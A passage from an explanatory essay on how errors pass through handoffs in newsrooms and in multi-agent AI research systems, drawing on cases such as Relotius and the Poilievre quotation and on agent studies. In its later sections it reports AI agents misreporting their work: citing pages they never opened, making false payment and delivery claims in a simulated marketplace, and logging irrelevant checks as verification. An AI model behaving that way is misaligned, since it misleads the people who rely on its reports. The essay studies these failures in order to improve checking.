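Only a few organisations, including Full Fact and Code for Africa, have a separate team of investigators to whom fact-checkers can refer recurring falsehoods. An investigator told Juneja and Mitra that in one such team, data analysts sift through large collections of social media posts, and a forensic team then profiles the most important accounts.

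To find those accounts, the investigators used one program to download tweets and another to draw a map of who had retweeted whom. Accounts that many others had retweeted stood out as influential. The investigators also traced viral posts back to the accounts that first shared them.

They publish a dossier that covers the background, the methods for collecting and analysing the data, the findings and a conclusion. One dossier examined an influence campaign in Uganda before the January 2021 elections. It begins with the country's politics and a few misleading tweets that started the investigation. The tweets used popular hashtags, such as #StopHooliganism, to spread false stories about the opposition, some based on old events from other countries. The investigators then explain how they collected related tweets, and attribute the campaign to supporters of the governing party, the National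 Resistance Movement.

A map of retweets can show which accounts spread a story, but not who paid for it or gave the orders. Investigators would need private messages or financial records to establish that. They also depend on platforms for data, and some of it has become harder to get since the interviews. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which fact-checkers had used to follow public Facebook pages.

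An investigator of AI errors would similarly group the mistakes from a large collection of reports and look for a common cause. Jeong's audit partly did this when it traced most of the invented records to one model's tendency to supply trial numbers from memory. Someone who knows that can change how the model works instead of repeatedly correcting the same mistake.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* describes a different pattern, a reliance on English-language sources. Researchers asked six commercial chatbots about news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia was cited most of all. A checker looking at one answer about Indian news might see a respectable citation and move on, because the reliance is visible only across many answers. It could give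 several chatbots the same blind spot about events that English sources cover badly.

### Outside tests of AI answers

External fact-checkers have started to test chatbots much as they check politicians. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking AI models about claims shortly before publishing its own fact-checks of them. For each claim, the reporter wrote a neutral question that an ordinary reader might ask and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. The reporters asked again after the fact-check was online to see whether the answers had changed. Because they had already investigated the claims, they could judge each answer against their own evidence.

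The charity reported 39 major errors from the first five months. Most of the models misidentified an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok and ChatGPT misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as showing Tel Aviv. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging London's mayor, then added a false claim about King Charles interfering in the city's affairs. It linked to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks. Checking only whether the cited page supported the claim might not have caught this error.

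The total of 39 isn't an error rate, because Full Fact didn't say how many questions its reporters asked. It matches the article's list of 33 mistakes from before publication and six from afterwards, and some entries on the list involve as many as four models. The questions were also unusually hard. Reporters chose the claims because they were false, misleading or in doubt, and many required identifying a picture or video, which most deep research reports don't do.

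Some answers improved after publication. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture later gave correct answers, and some models cited Full Fact's articles in other corrected answers. But two Gemini models still treated a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok dropped a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly stated that he wasn't the mayor.

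The companies objected to how Full Fact's reporters had reached the models, which was through an API, a connection meant for software developers. OpenAI said this wasn't the normal ChatGPT experience, and that linking to a social media post isn't the same as giving the model the picture or video itself. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. The first two objections are reasonable, since Full Fact acknowledged that it couldn't tell which versions people were using in apps or online. Google's retest is weaker evidence because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, when many of the fact-checks were presumably online for Gemini to find.

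Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles along with the claims they had to judge. The best arrangement scored 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. A model given PolitiFact's findings mainly needs to read them correctly, so the high score doesn't show that it could have investigated the claim itself. It would have no such help with a claim in a research report that nobody had checked before.

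Full Fact has since begun a broader test with more ordinary questions. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 questions that Full Fact staff asked leading models every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the sensitive civic questions. But models repeatedly gave outdated information and presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The staff also found a handful of clear inconsistencies, and one model failed to give a coherent answer.

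Other tests had different results, partly because the testers asked about different things. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by NPR and the company NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked them, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* describes an earlier test in which the BBC and 22 other public media organisations let chatbots use their content and then asked about particular stories. About 45 percent of the answers contained errors. These reviewers had an unusual advantage because the chatbots were describing the broadcasters' own journalism.

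### Outside reviews of research reports and papers

All of these tests used short answers. The most detailed outside review of full deep research reports is the *DeepFact* study by Huang and colleagues. Its specialists made many mistakes when they worked unaided, which is a reason not to treat one expert's verdict as the correct answer. They became much more accurate only after reconsidering their verdicts with evidence from a checking program. PolitiFact did something similar, though less formally, when it read Snopes before judging the DMX claim. In both cases, the later verdict may be better because it took account of an earlier one, but it is no longer independent of it.

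The specialists judged claims from finished reports. They could conclude that a claim was wrong, but a finished report doesn't show whether the searcher found a bad page, the researcher misread a good one or the orchestrator garbled the notes.

Large searches for invented references are closer to an investigator's work, since they look for one kind of error in thousands of texts. GPTZero found fabricated citations in about 1.1 percent of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. An outsider can run such a search without the authors' help, because it needs only the published reference lists and good bibliographic databases. But it can't establish whether a model or a person invented a reference, and it misses citations of real papers that have nothing to do with the sentence citing them.

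| Reviewers | What they could use | What they couldn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Full Fact's reporters | Their own finished investigation and answers from an API | Which version the public was using |
| The BBC and other broadcasters | Their original stories and the chatbots' answers | How the chatbot had turned the story into its answer |
| The specialists in *DeepFact* | Claims from finished reports, and later a program's evidence | The step at which a claim had gone wrong |
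| GPTZero | Published papers and their reference lists | Who or what had invented a reference |

A developer could save each search, the pages the agents opened and the notes they passed on, and give these to outside reviewers as a source file. A reviewer could then compare the notes with the saved pages to find where a mistake began.

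## Where newsroom handoffs have failed

After publishing a serious error, a newsroom sometimes traces it back through everyone who handled the text. The resulting accounts show what each reviewer gave the next, what the next one assumed and who eventually noticed the mistake. The six cases below show different kinds of handoff failure, though most involve more than one kind. Five involve AI-generated text, and one of those five concerns a book.

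### A skipped check: Margaux Blanchard at *WIRED*

In 2025 *WIRED* published a story about couples who get married in online spaces such as *Minecraft*. The writer, a freelancer using the name Margaux Blanchard, had sent a pitch that suited the magazine perfectly and answered the editor's notes promptly and pleasantly. Tobitt reports in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* that the story quoted several people who do not appear to exist.

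The magazine's management later called the story an AI fabrication and admitted that it had received neither a proper fact-check nor a reading by a more senior editor. First-time contributors should generally get both. The editor had a finished text and a cooperative writer, and apparently trusted that the writer was real and had done the interviews. A checker who tried to phone one of the couples would probably have found the problem within an hour.

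The problem came to light when Blanchard couldn't supply enough information for the magazine's payment system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. This made the editor suspicious, so they ran the story through two AI-detection tools, and both classified it as probably written by a human. Such tools estimate whether a person or an AI wrote the text, but they don't check whether the people in a story exist. Despite this result, the editor looked again at the details and wrote to Blanchard. The head of the research desk then investigated, and the magazine retracted the story.

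In *AI in journalism*, Tobitt (2026) describes how the *Mississippi Free Press* published an AI-written column by a fake author and became suspicious only when the name on the invoice didn't match. Policy Options (2026), a Canadian magazine, removed an article because it couldn't resolve concerns about the contributor's identity. An accounts department checks identities, but it isn't meant to be a layer of editorial review, and it usually starts work after the story is finished. It also wouldn't have caught a fabricator whose bank account matched the byline.

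### An author who controlled the evidence: Claas Relotius

*Der Spiegel* fact-checked Claas Relotius's work, but the checks failed to catch his fraud. He wrote or contributed to about 60 texts for the magazine and its website before a colleague exposed him in 2018. Brigitte Fehrle, one of the three investigators, writes in *The Relotius Scandal* that almost all of the texts contained errors or were completely false. *Der Spiegel* published the investigators' findings as *Der Fall Relotius* (2019).

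Relotius supplied much of the evidence for his own stories. The checker could look up a date or a place name independently, but often had only the reporter's word for a conversation in an Iraqi prison. The department's rules required less checking for descriptions of places and social settings in reportage, the narrative form Relotius specialised in, than for ordinary news. According to CJR's *How Der Spiegel was deceived by a fabulist* (2019), the magazine's checkers, unlike *The New Yorker*'s, didn't contact the people in a story. Relotius registered e-mail addresses and Facebook accounts for invented sources to show to editors and checkers.

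Relotius also influenced where the checker looked. He would ask for help with a minor point he claimed to be unsure about, then say that another didn't need looking up because the local police had confirmed it. This was easier because one person checked nearly everything from his section, whatever the subject, and seldom consulted the subject specialists who worked in teams in most of the department. Colleagues noticed that this checker's manuscripts were unusually "white", with few corrections on them. The checker settled so much in conversation that nobody else could tell which points were still open.

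The department itself concluded in January 2019 that very careful work could have uncovered the fabrications, but only if the checkers had been sceptical of Relotius from the start. He had made many ordinary factual errors that the checker missed, which together might have raised suspicion.

Readers had noticed some of the problems in Relotius's stories. On November 11, 2015, an editor of specialist magazines sent the editor-in-chief's office a calm, detailed e-mail about a story on an Englishwoman who had kept a First World War shell in her home as a vase. He thought a simple Google search had disproved it. He was partly right. The woman and the shell were real, but Relotius had taken details from British newspapers, including the false claim that the shell was still live.

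The office forwarded the e-mail the same day to the editor-in-chief, Klaus Brinkbäumer, and the head of Relotius's section, Matthias Geyer. Nobody replied to the reader or asked the checkers to look into it. Brinkbäumer recalled passing it on and asking the section to answer. He said section heads did so nine times out of ten. Geyer couldn't remember the e-mail, although the IT department was almost certain that it had arrived. Anyone who followed it up would have had to compare one of Relotius's stories with its sources, though the e-mail alone didn't prove that he was a fabricator.

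A second warning got lost in April 2017. A crew from the magazine's television arm met a boy whom Relotius had written about in Iraq, and found that his name, prison and plans differed from those in the article. A senior colleague remembered mentioning this in passing to one of the section's heads, though none of the heads recalled it. Relotius then visited the editing room and explained the differences away. At his request, the filmmaker changed the boy's name to match the article. The television team investigated no further, partly because they assumed that the magazine's checkers, whom Relotius had got past, had already verified the story.

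### How Juan Moreno exposed the fraud

Juan Moreno was a freelancer whom the magazine could drop at almost any time. In November 2018 he and Relotius wrote a joint story about migrants heading for the United States and a militia waiting at the border. Moreno reported from Mexico, and Relotius wrote the part about the militia. When Moreno saw the layout, he found that the man Relotius called Chris Jaeger had appeared in *The New York Times* as Chris Maloof.

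On the evening of November 14, Moreno confidentially sent the checker what he had. The next day the checker phoned to say that he was responsible only for normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author. The story appeared in the digital edition on November 16. Two days later Moreno sent Geyer a long e-mail setting out his evidence.

The editors gave Relotius that e-mail and asked him for a written answer. They did no research of their own, though in the investigators' view a message to Maloof's Instagram account or a call to the photographer might have settled the matter. Relotius had time to invent a defence, which Moreno didn't see until December 10. In the meantime the magazine printed a cover story on climate change with three passages by Relotius, supposedly from Kiribati, a Pacific island state he had never visited.

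On the day that issue came out, Moreno was in Arizona, gathering evidence at his own expense. He filmed a militia member, Tim Foley, who said he didn't know Relotius and rejected one detail of the story after another. A few days later Maloof showed the camera his hands, which didn't have the tattoos Relotius had described. Relotius responded with an e-mail from Foley's wife, which he had doctored to look like proof of a meeting, and a message from another supposed militiaman. To show how easily anyone could fake such a message, Moreno had a friend open an account with an address one digit different from the supposed militiaman's and send the newsroom an absurd message vouching for Relotius. On December 13, colleagues opened Relotius's work account and found the original of the doctored e-mail, and he confessed the same day.

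Moreno succeeded because he went to people directly, so Relotius could not speak for them. The checker had more experience in verification and a large department to help him, but he mostly examined what Relotius had given him.

The investigators proposed that section heads or checkers, never the author, should follow up reports of factual errors. They also proposed an extended check of one randomly chosen story each week, including the reporter's notes, recordings and contact details for the people in it. Another random story would get no check, so that writers had to work as if nobody would correct them. Fehrle wrote three years after the scandal that the magazine had adopted stricter documentation rules and set up an office to pursue readers' doubts. She thought a repeat was no longer really possible if people followed the rules, but Relotius had succeeded partly because people hadn't followed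 the old ones.

### A summary that became a quotation

On April 14, 2026, *The New York Times* published a fabricated quotation from Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party. The article said he had called politicians who switched parties "turncoats" in a speech in March. It also ran in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. An AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter had used it without checking. Willison (2026) reproduces the editors' note that admitted this.

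A summary is acceptable if it fairly describes what someone thinks, even if the person never used those words. But a quotation has to match the person's exact words, which only a recording, a transcript or a reliable witness can confirm. By adding quotation marks, the tool turned a summary that might have been fair into a false quotation. People who knew Poilievre's politics well might have been especially likely to miss the error, because the quotation sounded like him.

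The reporter received words attributed to a speaker and an occasion, like a real quotation in a reporter's notes. An editor reading the draft would have seen the same thing. The words came without a link to the speech, or even a label identifying them as the tool's own.

A reader named Iris seems to have found the mistake. Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* says she replied to the reporter's Bluesky post the day after publication. The correction came more than two weeks later, on May 1, and replaced the invented words with real ones from a speech in April. It isn't clear when her reply reached someone who could correct the article.

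The reporter was the paper's Canada bureau chief, not an unknown contributor. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) points out that the *Times* soon afterwards reminded its freelancers not to submit AI-generated material, though the *Times* said the reminder had nothing to do with recent events. The reminder wouldn't have prevented this mistake, since the reporter was on staff.

### Five rounds of editing and 26 faulty quotations

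Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* is about AI's effect on what people believe. In May 2026, five days after it went on sale, a *New York Times* reporter phoned to ask for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the American military research agency. Two days later, the *Times* reported that the book contained quotations made up by AI. Rosenbaum (2026) says in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that 26 quotations didn't hold up.

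The manuscript had been through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. By Rosenbaum's account, editors and proofreaders asked questions and challenged citations. They caught obvious errors, such as dead links and false DOI numbers, but missed faulty quotations that read smoothly.

The five rounds must have been weak at catching faulty quotations. If each round had caught half of those still in the text, the manuscript would have had to start with 26 × 2⁵ = 832 for 26 to survive, but the book has only a little over 400 citations. If each round had caught only a tenth, the manuscript would have started with about 44, which is much easier to believe.

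A manuscript can go through many rounds without anyone comparing each quotation with its source. An editor working on the argument has no particular reason to check quotations, and a proofreader may assume that the author or an earlier editor already has. Copy-editing of external fact-checks has a similar weakness, since only the first round concerns the evidence. If nobody is specifically assigned to check quotations, another general reader may add very little.

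Rosenbaum offers another explanation, that the AI "fixed" some quotations it was supposed to leave alone. He had used it to organise research, summarise documents and refine the language. If the AI reworded a quotation after an editor had checked it, the editor had not approved the printed wording. Both explanations may be true. Rosenbaum accepts responsibility for the errors. For the new edition he corrected a quotation attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, who had never said it, and confirmed the new wording with her by text message.

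### A supplier that nobody checked

On May 18, 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books. Ten of them didn't exist, though the list credited them to real authors. It credited Isabel Allende, for example, with a novel called *Tidewater Dreams*.

A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list and hadn't checked the titles. It went into a supplement produced by King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers, and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* ran it too. The *Sun-Times* said its newsroom had neither created nor approved the section. A representative of the paper's owner said the owner didn't usually review such supplements because they came from a newspaper publisher and it had assumed the supplier had an editorial process.

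A reader could easily have assumed that the *Sun-Times* had checked the list, while the *Sun-Times* assumed that King Features had. Any of them could have found the problem by searching a library catalogue. Readers found it within two days and posted pictures of the page online. Two newspapers had printed the list, but the second printing didn't make it any more credible, since neither paper had looked up the books.

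Outlets commonly trust another publisher's checks. In their 2018 survey, Borel and colleagues found that about half of the science outlets did not check aggregated content, which an outlet puts together from other publications' stories. A bought-in supplement is slightly different because the newspaper may print it unchanged. But in both cases the outlet can save money by assuming that someone else has checked the material, and it often has no record of what that person checked.

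### A checked story rewritten by software

In March 2026, McClatchy, which owns about 30 American newspapers, brought a tool called the "content scaling agent" to its *Sacramento Bee*. TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* reports that editors use it to turn reporters' stories into summaries, roundups and versions for particular audiences. The tool runs on Anthropic's Claude, according to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026).

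The following month the *Bee* used the tool for an article on the former congressman Eric Swalwell, whom several women had accused of sexual assault. One sentence confused one woman's experience with another's. CJR reports that someone noticed the error after publication and that the paper removed the sentence without printing a correction. Greg Farmer, McClatchy's vice president for local news, gave a milder account, saying that journalists had confirmed the article was factual before publication and that an editor later thought it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made one of the statements.

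This was only partly a case of editing after the check. Whatever checking the original story had received did not cover the AI version's new wording. But the original reporters did review the AI version, as McClatchy's policy required, and they missed the error.

They may have been looking for the wrong kind of mistake. McClatchy told its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". Someone who believes that will mostly look for clumsy phrasing or missing context. But a merged sentence can take every detail from the original story and still link a person to the wrong event. A reviewer who only asks whether each detail is familiar will pass it. To catch the error, the reviewer has to check the notes for who said each thing.

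The case also weakens Trattner's argument, from the Norwegian newsrooms, that reporters can check an AI summary quickly because they already know the story. The *Bee*'s reporters knew their story, and familiarity might even make errors harder to catch, because a reviewer can read a muddled sentence as what it was supposed to mean. We can't tell from one error whether this happens often.

It was also unclear who was responsible for the text. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*, reports that the *Bee*'s newsroom learned of the tool only when an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary. Most of the paper's unionised journalists then refused to put their names on its output, and those stories carried an editor's name instead. The reporters knew the material and were expected to catch mistakes, but they had publicly declined to stand behind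 the result. The editor named on the story usually hadn't done the reporting.

A different McClatchy tool caused a simpler failure at the *Idaho Statesman*. A Boise brewery announced in January that it would close, then in February that it would stay open. The paper reported both announcements correctly. That June, the tool compiled a list from the paper's own articles and included the brewery among the businesses closing. The brewery's co-owner told The Stranger that sales had since been down 20 to 50 percent, depending on the month (*The McClatchy News Group Is Pushing AI. Their Union Is Pushing Back*).

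The list agreed with the January article, but the check on that article had only established what was true in January, and the list was published in June. Editors usually review these lists, but the reporters who wrote the articles generally don't see them before publication. Fewer of those reporters are now available to ask. In September 2026 McClatchy laid off 10 of the 18 reporters and three of the four editors at the *Statesman*, according to Mills Rodrigo.

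### Who found the errors

| Case | Who or what exposed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| *WIRED* | A payment problem, then an editor | Suspicion arose within days of publication |
| Relotius | Moreno, mostly on his own initiative | Three years from the reader's e-mail |
| Poilievre quotation | Apparently a reader | Flagged the next day, corrected after 17 days |
| *The Future of Truth* | A reporter at another organisation | Five days after publication |
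| Summer reading list | Readers | Two days |
| Swalwell article | Unclear, though an editor changed the line | Shortly after publication |

In at least four of the six cases, the person who exposed the error had no assigned role in the review. Most of them used ordinary methods, such as asking for a source or looking up a title. It helped that they either didn't know or didn't care that someone else was supposed to have checked.

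Their warnings still had to reach someone who could correct the text, and this handoff failed repeatedly at *Der Spiegel*. In April 2017 a resident of Fergus Falls, Minnesota, tweeted at the magazine that Relotius's article about the town was fiction, and nobody there noticed. Another reader sent an annotated list of doubtful passages in a different story straight to Relotius, who replied so graciously that she dropped her suspicions. Even thousands of willing checkers do a publication little good if their messages go to the author or to an account nobody reads.

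McClatchy's journalists wanted clear rules for this stage. But in contract talks the company declined to set a policy on correcting errors in AI-created work, according to CJR's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026).

### What the scandals leave out

These cases show that a handoff can fail in a certain way, but not how often it does, because errors caught before publication usually leave no public record. *Der Spiegel*'s checkers removed hundreds of errors from one issue in 2008, and none of those errors became a scandal.

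The Blanchard affair shows how the record can capture failed checks more fully than successful ones. At least six outlets published work under that name. Several other editors had turned the writer down, but they mentioned it only after the scandal broke. One had asked for a reporting plan and made up an example of the kind of person the story needed. Blanchard promised to interview that made-up person. Another editor asked for earlier work and received two academic papers with Blanchard's name pasted over the real authors' names. Nobody knows how many other editors rejected a pitch and forgot about it, so the share of newsrooms that were fooled is unknown.

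Errors that nobody notices are also missing from the record. In January 2019 the magazine of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* caught an invented story by one of its writers before it went to print. The same person had written 43 texts for *Der Spiegel* and its website, so investigators there reviewed them and found two with serious fabrications. One, about football on the high seas, reworked an article that *Der Spiegel* had published in 1958, changing the Swedish ships to Norwegian ones. The reworked version had been online for more than eight years, and the investigators found it only because another publication had caught the writer.

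The known cases probably also lean towards errors that are easy to prove. A living politician, or anyone who heard the speech, can object to a false quotation, but nobody is as well placed to object when a report slightly overstates a study's findings, even if the overstatement does more damage. Journalists are also watching closely for AI mistakes, which may explain why five of these six cases involve AI.

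The weekly random check proposed at *Der Spiegel* would give a better picture of how common fabrication is, because it would examine stories that nobody had complained about. The investigators suggested choosing a page number at random, which would favor long stories, but that is easy to correct for. The small sample is a larger problem. If a magazine checked 52 randomly chosen stories in a year and found no fabrication, the true rate could still be nearly 6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. This calculation also assumes that the extended check would catch every fabrication, even when a reporter had forged the evidence.

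## Which of these failures recur between AI agents

When *Der Spiegel* investigated how Claas Relotius had deceived the magazine, the investigators had to rely partly on people's memories of e-mails and passing remarks. Agents in a deep research system pass text to one another, and a developer can save all of it, so researchers can count failures that newsrooms know about mainly from scandals. They have found counterparts to most of the newsroom failures, though often in tasks other than writing research reports.

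### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Most citation checks compare a finished report with the pages it cites. This can show that a sentence lacks support, but not which agent made the mistake. Hirsch and colleagues instead compare each agent's output with the material it received. They assume this material is correct and check whether the agent reported it faithfully and kept its citations. A magazine could do something similar by comparing a writer's draft with the notes, then the notes with the recordings.

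The test takes one sentence of an agent's output at a time. A language model searches everything the agent received and copies out the passages that support the sentence. It then checks whether those passages have citations and whether the sentence carries the same ones. A sentence can fail in four ways:

| Error | What the test finds | Example from AI-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The agent's inputs don't fully support the sentence | Commands for Google's cloud software that its manual doesn't contain |
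| Uncited input reliance | The inputs support it, but only with the help of passages that have no citation | A technical explanation from a researcher's unsourced note |
| Uncited output | The inputs had citations, but the sentence has none | A paraphrase of Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders, without the link |
| Insufficient citations | The sentence has citations, but not all the ones it needs | A percentage of PwC's income, citing a press release that doesn't give it |

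For an excerpt copied word for word from a page, the only question is whether cutting it out of its context changed the meaning.

The researchers trace an error in the final report back to where it began. They take a sentence that its cited pages don't support and test the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator passes, they use the supporting passages to identify which agent supplied the information, and test that agent next. The trace ends at an agent that fails or at the original web page.

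### Where the errors began in three systems

Hirsch and colleagues ran both kinds of test on AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, a third open-source system that uses one small model for all its agents. They used 20 research questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question.

| System | Agent and task | Sampled outputs with a mistake | Final-report errors traced to it |
|---|---|---|---|
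| AI-Q | Searcher, excerpts from single pages | 3.8% | 0% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries of single pages | 0.9% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries of single pages | 14.9% | 0% |
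| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

Agents that condensed one page at a time made few mistakes. Those that combined several sources did much worse, although the strength of the model mattered too. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, which give their strongest model to the orchestrator, most of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations. In TrajectoryKit, 95 percent of the errors in the final reports were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it. The researchers didn't swap models between roles, so they can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the role.

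AI-Q's researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as its orchestrator, yet the trace attributed 84.7 percent of final-report errors to the orchestrator. This is partly because much of what a researcher writes never reaches the report. The trace also runs backwards and stops at the first failure, so if a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the trace records only the dropped citation. The 84.7 percent is therefore the share of errors for which the orchestrator was the last agent to go wrong, and the researcher may have contributed to more than the 14.8 percent attributed to it.

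About 31 percent of AI-Q's final-report errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. An uncited claim may still be true. The sentence about Berkshire Hathaway's letter, for example, was a fair paraphrase that a reader could have confirmed by finding the letter. A hallucination may also be true, because the term here covers any sentence that the agent's inputs didn't support. In one case the orchestrator added points that were in none of its inputs but appeared on the cited page, perhaps because they were in the model's training data.

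The tests are sometimes wrong. The software matched people's verdicts 76 percent of the time and their choice of supporting passages for 75 percent of the relevant sentences. Choosing the wrong passage can lead the software to trace an error to the wrong agent, so the results are more reliable for showing roughly how errors divide among agents than for judging any one sentence.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried to repair AI-Q. Since excerpts from single pages were its most reliable material, they replaced the researchers' notes with excerpts from the pages that the notes cited. On 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent and citation precision from 87.6 to 94.1 percent, while the overall quality score barely changed. The gain in recall is uncertain because each recall figure has a standard error of about four percentage points. Comparing the results question by question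 would show how much of the gain could be due to chance.

A simpler fix was to add one sentence telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations. Recall rose about as much, to 69.6 percent. Uncited sentences fell from 48 to 13 percent of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors overall fell only from 70 to 60 percent. The other two kinds of citation error must therefore have grown from about 22 to 47 percent. The instruction probably made the orchestrator add citations more often, but not always the right ones.

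### When the first input is wrong

Relotius's checkers compared his stories with evidence he had supplied, so a story could match its file and still be false. The same failure occurs between AI agents without any sign of deceit. In one AI-Q run, a search tool summarised several articles about a US Space Force office that coordinates operations between the Earth and the Moon. The summary included a commitment to put tracking data into shared databases for military and civilian users, which none of the articles mentioned. The researcher repeated the commitment and attached links to the articles, and the orchestrator shortened it and kept the links.

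Both agents passed their own tests because each accurately represented what it received. The report linked to real articles about the right office, so readers would have discovered the problem only by looking for the commitment in those articles.

The case also resembles the *Chicago Sun-Times* reading list, because the invented summary came from an outside supplier, the search service Tavily. AI-Q took in the summary, and the agents that handled it later had no independent information that cast doubt on it.

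Another error became harder to spot as it passed between agents. A researcher agent invented commands for Google's cloud software and cited the real manual. The orchestrator left out the commands and wrote a vaguer sentence about scheduling. Editors often make a doubtful claim vaguer to be safe, but here that removed the details a checker could most easily have looked up.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) describes tests with planted falsehoods. Models that relied on a misled agent's report nearly always repeated its error, but never did so when they also had the original record. Checking the original source also worked at *Der Spiegel*, where Juan Moreno exposed Relotius by going to the people in the story.

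A second agent's agreement doesn't help if that agent hasn't looked at the source either. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), an analysis of incidents involving autonomous agents, describes agents that adopted a claim because one peer asserted it and another confirmed it. The 29 articles about coffee in *Der Spiegel*'s archive offered the same kind of confirmation.

### When the assignment changes on the way

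The newsroom cases mostly concerned text moving towards publication. Agents also hand off work in the other direction, when an orchestrator tells another agent what to look up. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Delegation* that these instructions can change the question.

Researchers asked four models for simple facts, such as the publication years of books and the growth rates of economies. One question concerned *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, the orchestrator, asked another agent for the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The agent answered 2015, which was right for the song but wrong for the original question. A checker who compared the answer with its source would have found no error.

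A single agent with web search and an orchestrator that had to delegate both averaged 77 percent accuracy on facts from before the models' training ended. On newer facts, the single agent averaged 75 percent and the orchestrator 66 percent. The effect of delegating varied widely. GPT-5's accuracy on recent economic growth fell from 89 to 35 percent when it had to delegate, while the smaller model Qwen often did better.

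Orchestrators also missed failed searches. When a website refused access to a page, single agents got 73 percent of the affected items right, compared with 54 percent under compulsory delegation. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another source, while an orchestrator sees only the other agent's final answer, which may not mention it. Telling agents to report failed visits helped only to a limited extent, so the orchestrator also has to use that information well.

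### Checks that agents skip

*WIRED* had a fact-checking process but didn't apply it to Margaux Blanchard's story. Agents also skip checks that are available to them. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT Luna 5.6 opened none of the pages it cited in 45 of its 65 reports, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened none in 44 of 65. Luna worked mainly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, or about 100 words.

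*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a simulated marketplace. The agents had tools for checking bank balances and stock, but they sent most e-mails containing factual claims without checking those claims. Some made false statements about payments that could have been checked against the bank ledger.

Other agents checked current stock before stating that a past delivery had taken place, although current stock couldn't show whether it had. They did this immediately before 51.4 percent of false delivery claims but only 15.9 percent of true ones. The editor at *WIRED* made a comparable mistake by running Blanchard's story through AI-detection tools. A record that an agent "checked" something is therefore not much use unless it also includes which check the agent ran.

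In the simulated office work of *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), agents often tried to continue a job themselves when they should have passed it to a specialist. Others passed it on but left out information the specialist needed, and later work then relied on placeholders or invented content.

### Claims that lose their qualifications

The false quotation attributed to Pierre Poilievre began as a summary but lost its label as one. Research agents can similarly lose the words that limit a claim to what the evidence supports. Singha Roy and colleagues found this problem in every system they tested, and it tended to follow one of three patterns.

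An agent may combine results that nobody has tested together. One report described three techniques that can each make large AI models cheaper to run in some settings, and concluded that using all three would keep even the largest models fast, but its evidence didn't include a test of the combination. An agent may also drop the conditions under which a result holds, or present a partial solution as a complete one. One report said that a training method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of uneven data, although the cited research found that performance still declined as the data became more uneven.

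Questions that ask which of two approaches is better seem to encourage smoothing, because the agent drops qualifications to justify a choice. A person who wants a careful report could first ask what the evidence shows about each approach, and then ask which is better. Broad requests for an overview also seem to cause problems.

The researchers also tested whether the evidence gathered by their detection program could improve a draft. They gave it to Luna and Sonnet 5 and had them revise their reports without searching again. Scores on a separate, expert-written marking scheme rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5. When the models were given the full text of every cited document instead, they had five to ten times as much to read, and scores rose by 4.1 and 9.7 points. A reviewer may therefore do better to pass on the relevant passages than whole documents.

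Most of this evidence comes from whole systems, so it doesn't show that the qualifications disappeared between agents. A single model can lose them while condensing its sources. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) explains how a handoff could worsen the loss. The first agent may have several plausible answers, but the next one takes a single answer as input and receives it without the first agent's doubts.

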